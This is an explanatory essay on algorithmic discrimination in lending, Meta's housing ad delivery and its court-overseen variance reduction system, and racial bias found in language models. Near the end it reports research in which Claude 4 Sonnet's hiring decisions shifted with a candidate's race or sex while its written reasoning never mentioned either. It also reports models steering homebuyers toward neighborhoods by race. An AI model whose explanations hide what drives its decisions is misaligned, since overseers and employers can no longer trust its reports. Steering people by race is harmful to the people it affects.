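Two models can predict defaults about equally well and still lead a lender to approve quite different people. Lenders therefore sometimes look for a "less discriminatory algorithm," one that performs about as well as the original but produces a smaller disparity. Suppose the lender in the example finds that half of the applicants with $15,000 to $29,999 have paid their rent on time for two years, and that only 4 percent of that half default. If the lender approves them too, the approval rate rises to 80 percent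 for white applicants and 55 percent for Black applicants. The default rate among approved borrowers rises only from 3.3 to 3.4 percent.

This search anticipates the last step of a disparate impact case, when the plaintiff proposes a less harmful alternative. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders conduct the search. Every lender covered by fair lending law had a team for it. The team first checks the inputs, often with lists of "green," "yellow" and "red" variables, and rejects race and its obvious proxies. It then tests the riskiest models for unequal results.

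One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. In the example, it rises from 0.57 to 0.69 when the lender considers rent. To calculate it, the lender has to know or estimate applicants' race. Mortgage applicants can state their race, but for most other loans lenders estimate it from surnames and addresses. Addresses help predict race partly because American neighborhoods are still segregated.

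If the gap is large, most lenders try removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This "drop-one" method suits simple formulas, but a complex model can often reconstruct a missing input from others. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Samad and colleagues recommend a less demanding first step, comparing different types of model before adjusting the details of any one.

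How much accuracy to give up to reduce a disparity is a business decision, and lenders often choose to give up none. One participant said that modelers would object to a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy. Another complained that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, but would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. This difference is hard to explain unless lenders care less about reducing disparities.

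Lenders are also afraid of committing disparate treatment while trying to avoid disparate impact. Many do not let the people who build a model see applicants' race, or even the results of the fairness tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modelers an automatic bias checker but limited how often they could use it, to keep them from inferring the racial data from repeated checks.

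Some lenders set a low standard. One treated a model as low risk if the racial gaps in its predicted defaults were no worse than those in past defaults. This is partly reasonable because lenders need realistic predictions, but it makes the existing gap the benchmark. A lender could meet that standard without checking whether another input, such as rent records, would identify more people who would repay.

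Participants said visits from federal examiners motivated this work much more than the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." The sample did not include small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have been careful about what they admitted. Still, the interviews give some reason to expect less testing after the federal government changed the rules in 2026.

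### The change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and Regulation B explains how to comply with it. From 1977, the regulation included an "effects test" for disparate impact. Under its official commentary, neutral factors in credit scoring systems could fail that test. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and declared that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The change took effect on July 21.

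The CFPB's main argument is about the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing laws, which refer to the effects of a practice. The Act has no such language and only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original rule, relied entirely on congressional committee reports.

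Those reports are also the best argument on the other side. In 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Congress then left the effects test in place for nearly fifty years, and lower courts have accepted claims based on it. But the Supreme Court has never decided the question, and its current majority usually gives a statute's text much more weight than committee reports. The CFPB probably has the better chance before that Court, as Consumer Finance Monitor suggests.

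The practical arguments are more evenly matched. Supporters say the change will reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging new credit programs that reach more people, according to America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*. Critics say the change will make discrimination much harder to prove as lenders rely more on AI. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the government will now need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. A lender that trains a model on past loans may have no such emails, because the model can produce a racial disparity without anyone discussing race.

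The CFPB also barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which some banks had created to reach underserved borrowers. Under Regulation B, a bank no longer has to justify an unintended racial gap, and it has fewer ways to reduce that gap voluntarily. Seattle's school board was in a similar position after *Parents Involved*.

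Lenders may not stop testing immediately. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, many will keep their compliance programs because borrowers and regulators have five years to bring a claim and a future administration could restore the old rule. The Act reduces this risk, however, by protecting lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

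### Lawsuits, the states and the housing department

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, test lending models for discrimination, so the rule also threatens their business. NFHA (2026), the complaint, argues that the CFPB dismantled basic protections in the Act. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. On October 29, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organizations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts.

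Mortgages are less exposed to the change than car loans, credit cards or small-business loans, because the Fair Housing Act covers them too. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate impact claims. A plaintiff must show that the defendant's own policy caused the disparity, so a lender could argue that unequal savings caused it instead. Duke Power's employees did not have to explain why Black workers were less likely to have diplomas, but it is uncertain whether courts would treat a borrower the same way.

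State law also still applies. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey recognize disparate impact in lending. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state said Earnest's model had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by considering the average default rate at the college each applicant attended. Using that rate resembles using a neighborhood grade, since the lender judges applicants partly by how others from the same place repaid. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and housing, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

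Every state also has a consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive practices. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A rejected applicant might meet the first two conditions fairly easily, since she cannot inspect the model or change her family's history. The third could be harder to meet, because cheaper loans for everyone else may count as a benefit. Seven states exempt most lenders from their consumer protection laws.

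In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed to delete its regulation on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and leave the matter to the courts. Deleting it would not overrule the Supreme Court, but borrowers would lose a written standard for proving their case, though HUD has revised that standard repeatedly since 2013 (Spencer Fane, 2026). HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule yet.

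In August, HUD proposed a second change, this time to its Title VI rules for organizations that receive its money. It would remove references to discriminatory effects and a requirement that recipients act to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination. Justice Brennan cited a similar requirement in *Bazemore*. HUD argues that the threat of disparate impact claims pushes organizations into racial balancing. The interviews with lenders only partly support this. They show confusion about what the law allows, but they also describe lenders that hide racial data from their modelers and refuse to give up any accuracy.

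HUD also says that the Constitution permits a government to remedy its own past discrimination but does not require it to. That is hard to reconcile with *Green* and *Fordice*, which required formerly segregated schools and universities to dismantle what remained of their old systems. The Supreme Court has not imposed the same duty on housing agencies in general, so the requirement HUD wants to delete may be the clearest statement of such a duty for a local authority that once ran segregated projects.

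## Housing advertisements on Facebook

A lender can judge only the people who apply for a mortgage, and who applies depends partly on who hears about a home. The Fair Housing Act therefore covers housing advertisements too. Facebook at first gave advertisers a menu option to exclude people by ethnicity. After Facebook removed that option, its software still showed some housing ads to racially skewed audiences that the advertisers had not asked for.

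### Exclusion from a menu

Advertisers on Facebook choose which users may see an ad, for example by town, age or interests. In 2016, ProPublica's reporters bought housing ads that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", and Facebook ran them. Facebook had inferred these affinities from users' activity on the site, without asking for their race. It later renamed the category "multicultural affinity" and listed it as a behavior instead of a demographic trait. Reporters later found that advertisers could still exclude ethnic and religious groups, or get a similar result by excluding certain ZIP codes, much as redlining did.

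A landlord who used this menu to hide an ad from Black users committed disparate treatment, like one who turns Black tenants away in person. The exclusion was explicit, as in a segregation statute, so nobody needed statistics to find it. It was less clear who was responsible, because the landlord picked the group and Facebook supplied the list. Facebook argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." It sought protection under Section 230, a federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what other people publish on them.

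In March 2019, Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Communications Workers of America, a labor union. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that Facebook agreed to build a separate portal for ads about housing, jobs and credit. Advertisers there could not select people by age, gender, cultural affinity or ZIP code, and any area they chose had to have a minimum radius. According to Housing Online, Facebook also removed categories related to race, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Some ads still got past these restrictions, including a job ad that a Wisconsin health care agency later aimed at people with an "African American multicultural affinity" and hid from anyone over 54.

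The settlement mainly restricted what advertisers could choose. Nine days later, HUD accused Facebook of housing discrimination, and its case also covered how Facebook's own software picks an ad's viewers. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that this process created discrimination.

### How Facebook picks an ad's viewers

Whenever Facebook has room to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Facebook ranks the ads by

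total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score,

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Here is how a landlord's ad might fare with two users, both of whom the landlord wants to reach. The numbers are invented.

| | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's bid for a click | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted chance of a click | 2% | 1% |
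| Quality score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total value of the landlord's ad | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total value of the best rival ad | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ad the user sees | Landlord's | Rival's |

Paul never learns about the apartment because the software predicts that he is half as likely as Nora to click on the ad. If it generally predicts fewer clicks from Black users on ads for expensive apartments, it will show those ads to fewer of them, even when the landlord hasn't excluded anyone.

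An auction can skew an audience even without a difference in predicted clicks. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker advertised careers in science and technology and found that the ads reached more men, although women were more likely to click. They suspected that women were more expensive to reach. Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running the same ad with the same targeting on daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55 percent men at the lowest budgets and under 45 percent at the highest.

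This bias arises in deployment. An ad's audience depends on the advertiser's budget and on other advertisers' bids that day, so an engineer who examined only the click predictions would miss part of the problem.

### What the researchers found in 2019

To isolate the effect of an ad's content, Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of jobs, with five pictures for each. They ran all the ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. Every ad therefore faced the same competition, and any difference between the audiences that two ads reached had to come from how Facebook handled the ads.

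Facebook tells advertisers the gender and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore inferred race from region, using North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They uploaded records for about 900,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham regions and about 890,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other regions. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. They could not assign a race to the roughly one-tenth of views that came from outside these regions.

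Facebook showed ads for lumber industry jobs to an audience that was over 90 percent men and over 70 percent white. The audience for janitor job ads was over 65 percent women and over 75 percent Black. In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 percent women.

The researchers ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions used for white and Black voters the second time, so that a local taste for cheap houses would not look like a racial difference. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27 percent for a luxury rental to 49 percent for a cheap house for sale. Neither number means much by itself, because white and Black voters on the lists may not have used Facebook equally. An unrelated ad that linked to Google had about the same racial mix in its audience as the housing ads with the largest share of Black viewers. The unusual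 result was therefore the small share of Black users in the audience for cheap houses for sale.

The researchers also tested whether Facebook was just responding to the clicks each ad received. They ran ads with pictures that were 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all American users, Facebook still showed ads with stereotypically masculine pictures to audiences that were roughly 60 percent men, compared with 45 percent for feminine ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the images and predicted who would be interested.

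The study covered only the researchers' own ads, so it does not show how Facebook delivers housing ads in general. It also does not claim that every skew is wrong, since few people would object if a cosmetics ad reached mostly women. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the advertiser alone decides who sees an ad, and they explain why the disparity remained after Facebook removed the ethnic categories. The 2019 settlement may even have given Facebook's software more influence, because advertisers who cannot narrow their audience leave more of the choice to the auction.

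Later audits found similar problems. Facebook's "Lookalike" tool searched for users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. After the settlement, the company offered a restricted version called Special Ad Audience for housing, job and credit ads, but a team led by Piotr Sapiezynski found that it still produced demographically biased audiences. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites this audit and others that found skewed delivery of job and education ads.

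### A settlement about results

HUD's case went to the Justice Department, which sued Facebook's owner, by then renamed Meta, in June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, this was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department challenged the targeting options, the Lookalike and Special Ad Audience tool, and the delivery system. It alleged disparate treatment, because Meta had designed algorithms that relied on traits such as race and sex, and disparate impact, because the algorithms affected groups differently.

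No court ruled on either claim, because the parties settled on the day the department sued. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads, not to offer housing advertisers any targeting option that describes or relates to a protected trait, and to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed. The penalty was trivial for Meta, and its more important promise was to build a system, under court oversight, that would reduce the disparities in delivery.

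Meta called it the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people an advertiser was willing to reach, the eligible audience, with the people who actually saw the ad. For each group, it calculates what share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days went to that group, and what share of the views of this particular ad did. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

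variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

The table shows how this might work for an imaginary apartment ad.

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The differences add up to 24, so the variance is 12 percent, meaning that 12 of every 100 views would have to go to someone in a different group for the shares to match. Meta knows most users' gender from their profiles, but it has to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes, as many lenders do.

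When the variance is too high, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning. With a multiplier of 1.6 for Paul, the landlord's ad would have a total value of 0.21 and beat the rival ad. With a multiplier of 0.7 for Nora, its total value would drop to 0.19 and it would lose. A machine learning model determines whether to adjust a bid up or down, based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. It learned from past data which adjustments reduce the variance, and it does not receive the user's race or gender. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the effect is the same as if Meta had used those traits directly.

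The system corrects only the disparity that Meta adds. If a landlord advertises within a fixed distance of a suburb and 90 percent of the eligible views there go to white users, the system's target is an audience that is 90 percent white, regardless of why the suburb is mostly white.

### Targets and compliance reports

Meta had to bring only a certain percentage of housing ads below a fixed variance, and the targets rose in stages during 2023. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 views, along with the results in the first report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance.

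| Variance | First target | First result | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Meta passed easily on sex and more narrowly on race. In the first report and in later ones, Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. The match offers limited reassurance, because Guidehouse only recalculated percentages from data that Meta had already totaled. It ran no test ads and had no access to Meta's internal systems. Meta proposed and paid the firm, though the Justice Department had to approve it.

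In the school cases, a judge could use racial ratios only after finding a violation. Meta accepted numerical targets without anyone proving that it had intended to discriminate, or even that it had broken the law. As a result, the remedy came much sooner than it would have after a trial about engineers' motives, but the case set no precedent for other platforms.

Meta presents the system as a step toward fairness that keeps the benefits of personalized advertising. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), it announced plans to extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Meta engineers Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that people increasingly consider such variances "potentially indicative" of algorithmic bias, which is well short of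 admitting discrimination.

### Fewer viewers at a higher price

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of ads for hair products, golf, colleges, insurance and financial services. They labeled one ad in each pair as housing, which should switch the system on, and left the other unlabeled. Each ad had a budget of $20 for 24 hours.

The system reduced racial variance. Without it, the variance was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured race, and with it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. These figures probably overstate the system's effect somewhat, because the researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average results of the ads with the system on.

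But the ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad, so the system had made the audience more equal partly by showing the ad to fewer people. Six comparisons are not many, and the housing label may change delivery in other ways that Meta does not disclose. Still, the reduced reach is a serious criticism of a remedy meant to widen access to housing.

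The researchers also found weaknesses in the targets:

- The formula counts views, not people. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman would count as perfectly equal.
- Every ad above the minimum size counts the same. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81 percent target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Nobody has shown that it does this.
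- The targets cover only housing. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad instead, 55 to 60 percent of its views went to Black users, compared with 43 to 44 percent under the housing label and 60 to 65 percent with no label. Meta's voluntary extension therefore did much less than the version the settlement required.

Job ads remain in dispute. A group called Real Women in Trucking has accused Meta of steering them by gender and age. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) includes the case among the 15 enforcement actions it examines.

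Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most of the tests, this reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did. Fairer delivery therefore doesn't have to raise the price. However, their method openly selects viewers by race, which the 2019 settlement had stopped advertisers from doing. Whether a company may use race in this way to correct a disparity is contested.

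### The end of the agreement

The U.S. Department of Justice had told the court in a letter that the agreement was due to end on June 27, 2026. In April 2025, while the agreement was still in force, an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules (Federal Register). *Discrimination cases unravel as Trump scraps core civil rights tenet* (Mark and Meckler, 2025) reported that the administration was unwinding settlements based on those rules. Meta's settlement does not seem to have been one of them, perhaps because the complaint also alleged disparate treatment.

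Neither the U.S. Department of Justice nor Meta appears to have announced an extension or said whether the Variance Reduction System is still running. There is also little public record of compliance during the last part of the agreement. The department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024, and the department has not updated the page since January 2025.

The limits on targeting are easier to check because any advertiser can see whether an option has returned to the menu. In September 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, had a copy of Meta's rules that still restricted targeting by age, gender and ZIP code for housing ads, though the copy may have been older. Meta never shows advertisers how it adjusts their bids, but researchers could repeat the paired test to check whether Meta still adjusts them. If the housing label no longer makes an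 ad's audience more balanced, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

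## Language models told to treat groups alike

Meta built its system to correct an ad's audience after the software had skewed it, whereas developers of language models mostly try to prevent bias. They train a model to reject racist statements and to treat people the same regardless of race, often by having people rate its answers. In one respect, the result resembles American life after the civil rights laws, when equal rules coexisted with unequal results, as under the free choice of schools in *Green*.

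Researchers look for such a gap with two kinds of test. In an explicit (or overt) test, they name the group and ask the model about it directly, for example by asking what African Americans are like. In an implicit (or covert) test, they use a cue, such as a dialect, or a task that seems harmless, such as sorting words. These terms come from psychology, but here they describe patterns in a model's answers rather than a hidden opinion.

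### The same message in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, which many but not all Black Americans speak. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in this dialect with translations into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real." Without mentioning race, the researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely a model was to continue with particular adjectives. They tested 12 versions of five models, of which GPT-4 was the most advanced.

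When researchers asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "passionate," "intelligent" and "ambitious." For speakers of African American English, they included "suspicious," "aggressive" and "ignorant." Across the models tested, the stereotypes about the dialect's speakers most resembled those that Americans expressed about Black people in a 1933 study.

African American English also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 percent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 percent of the time. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of speakers of African American English and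 22.8 percent of speakers of standard English.

The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which was, to see whether the training helped. They scored the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, but the average for speakers of the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03.

The trials were very artificial, since courts don't decide murder cases from a tweet, and the before-and-after comparison covers only one pair of models. But the study showed that a model that passes a test naming Black people can still fail one that doesn't name them.

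### What a word-sorting test measures

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) began with a model that looked fair. On questions that gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly identified the lack of information 98 percent of the time instead of falling back on a stereotype.

The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with groups. The model gets a mixed list of words and writes one of two group labels beside each. For a test about girls, boys and school subjects, the score is

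bias = (humanities' share of the girls' subjects) + (sciences' share of the boys' subjects) − 1.

In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to girls, five of them humanities, and seven to boys, five of them sciences. That answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 is completely stereotyped. In an example the researchers highlighted, GPT-4 scored 1 because it assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant words to "white."

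Across eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared in the word lists. The researchers also had the models make small decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and then recommended one as a secretary and the other as an executive. It more often recommended the Black candidate as the secretary. The bias was weaker in such decisions than in the word lists.

One difficulty is that "black" and "white" are also colors. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with and without the later training that developers call alignment. Alignment cut agreement with statements linking "black" to bad things from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But in word-pairing tasks, where 50 percent would mean no bias, the share of biased answers rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colors, the share was similar,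 at 93.6 percent. With names like DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5 percent, below the neutral point.

Some of the most striking results, perhaps including GPT-4's perfect score, may therefore be due in large part to what English speakers write about darkness and light. That cannot fully explain the results, because Bai and colleagues also found a weaker bias with African names.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before. They ran it with and without "reasoning," in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering.

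| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Reasoning helped most with associations between race and guilt, and least with words for skin tone such as "dark" and "light," which fits the explanation about colors. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used a medical version of the test and found an average bias of 0.38, and 0.61 for race. The result clearly replicates, but how a model sorts words is weak evidence of how it would treat an applicant.

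### Newer tests of dialects and names

The dialect result has also held up in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The standard English version got better ratings on almost every trait, though most differences were small to moderate. When a model rated both versions side by side, the gap usually grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This is worrying for hiring, because employers compare candidates.

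Formality may explain part of this gap. The models rated the text rather than its author, and a casual tweet may well be less "sophisticated" than its translation even if its author is no less able. In separate ratings, the differences were largest for traits such as being articulate and negligible for determination.

Hofmann and colleagues' other finding, that models answer favorably when asked about African Americans by name, is less secure. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports unfavorable adjectives for African Americans in every model it tested, even when the prompt named them. Kondapally and colleagues found that labeling the dialects widened the gap in side-by-side comparisons in two of their three models.

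In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models on judgments of tenants, neighbors and roommates. On average, African American English made negative adjectives about 17 percent more likely than standard English did. This was only modestly larger than the effect of trivial changes, such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue." Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of "foreign" for a neighbor by 135 percent, but for a roommate it raised the probabilities of both "loud" and "quiet," which is hard to read as a stereotype.

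The results are very different when names signal race. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models screen applicants for entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with big American employers.

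None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had almost no gap by race or sex. One model from 2023 is weak evidence of how earlier models behaved, but the later results do not fit the idea that language models always reproduce old prejudice.

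The wording of a job ad can also change which group a model favors. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led most models to score nonwhite candidates higher than white ones, by up to 2.03 points. Language about "cultural fit" led a Mistral model to score them 1.27 points lower.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) helps explain why these studies disagree. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models, including GPT-5.2, 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race by a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and labels often produced differences, but not always in the same direction.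 In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favored Black users and others favored white users. An audit that uses only names could therefore clear a model that treats people differently because of how they write.

### Advice on where to live

Housing advice is a good test because a model can steer people by race without saying anything racist. Home buyers can already search Zillow's listings inside ChatGPT by describing what they want. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to recommend five zip codes to a buyer in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The buyer was Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. Some prompts gave no other details, while others added a budget and commute, or a wish for a safe and walkable neighborhood.

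The prompts stated the buyer's race, and the models answered with zip codes, which can also indicate race. In a segregated city, a list of five zip codes can look neutral and still send someone to a mostly Black area. For each kind of buyer, the researchers calculated how often a model recommended each zip code and checked whether that rate rose with the share of residents of the buyer's race.

When given no details about buyers beyond their race, at least one of the seven models steered Black buyers toward Black areas in each of the four cities, and at least one steered white buyers toward white areas. At least one also steered Hispanic buyers toward Hispanic areas in every city except Houston. Usually only one model steered Black buyers this way, though more did in Los Angeles. Adding preferences typically increased the number of models that steered.

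The result for white buyers is weaker than it looks, because a model may send buyers who mention no race to the same white areas. An earlier audit of GPT-4 found that its default recommendations closely resembled those for white buyers. The clearest evidence comes from Chicago, where the researchers compared buyers with the same family needs. GPT-4o and Claude sent the Black buyers to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many with high poverty and low incomes. They sent everyone else, including buyers who gave no race, mainly to the North Side.

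Houston was an exception. When Black buyers there described their preferences, the models stopped steering them toward Black areas and in some cases steered them away. The researchers suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the link between race and place, but they did not test this.

A real estate agent who gave the Chicago advice would risk violating the Fair Housing Act, which forbids steering. The models in the study are now old and had no internet access, so a buyer today might get different advice. Buyers also rarely state their race, and Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that a name might have less effect than an explicit label.

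### Where the gap comes from

Some of the bias comes from pretraining, the initial next-word training on huge amounts of text. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* describes research showing that African American names occur near negative words more often than European American names do. A model that predicts text well will pick up such patterns, even if no single sentence is racist. The web also contains mocking imitations of African American English.

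Developers then filter the text and train the model on people's ratings. Hofmann and colleagues argue that both steps remove mainly what people recognize as racism. A rater can mark down an insult, but has no reason to object when the model recommends a cook's job unless she also sees what it recommended to a standard English speaker. Consistent with this, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect kept stereotyped content about people's upbringing but expressed it more cheerfully than real speakers did.

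Sun and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside a smaller version of Llama 3. They took the numbers the model had computed for "black" during a word-pairing task and copied them into a new question about whether a word referred to race or color. The aligned version favored color, while the version without alignment very slightly favored race. The researchers think alignment suppresses a biased answer only when the model represents the question as being about race.

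None of this explains why so many newer models favor Black names. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training overcorrected, but they did not compare versions of a model before and after that training.

The comparison with formal legal equality also fails here. After a law requires equal treatment, inequality can persist because people differ in their savings, schooling and addresses. In the dialect and résumé tests, the two people differ only in the cue, so the model itself creates the difference in outcome. This is more like a clerk applying an equal rule unequally than like de facto segregation. As with the paired mortgage applications, rejecting someone because his name sounds Black or white is disparate treatment. Dialect is harder to classify because not every Black American speaks African American English, so a court might treat it as a neutral criterion and ask about disparate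 impact instead.

It is also hard to call the bias a vestige of official segregation. Millions of private writers produced the text, and nobody can say how much of the pattern in it goes back to government. The housing advice comes closer, since the neighborhoods partly reflect the FHA's decisions.

### Which fixes hold up in realistic tasks

The easiest fix is to tell the model to be unbiased. In the mortgage test with GPT-4 Turbo, this removed the gap in approvals. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such instructions also worked in simple hiring tests, but often failed when the prompt was more realistic. When the prompt included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points,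 always in favor of Black and female candidates. Removing the company's language about diversity made little difference.

Asking the models to explain their decisions was no more reliable. It removed the racial gap in three leading models when the prompt described Meta's culture, but the gap came back when the researchers also asked for the top 10 percent. For 63 résumés they examined, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer could not have detected the bias from the explanations alone.

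Researchers have also tried following up a model's answer with the question "Could you be wrong?" In *Could you be wrong* (2025), this led ChatGPT to point out the bias in its own word associations. That helps a person reading the answers, but it does not show that an automated screening system would make fairer decisions.

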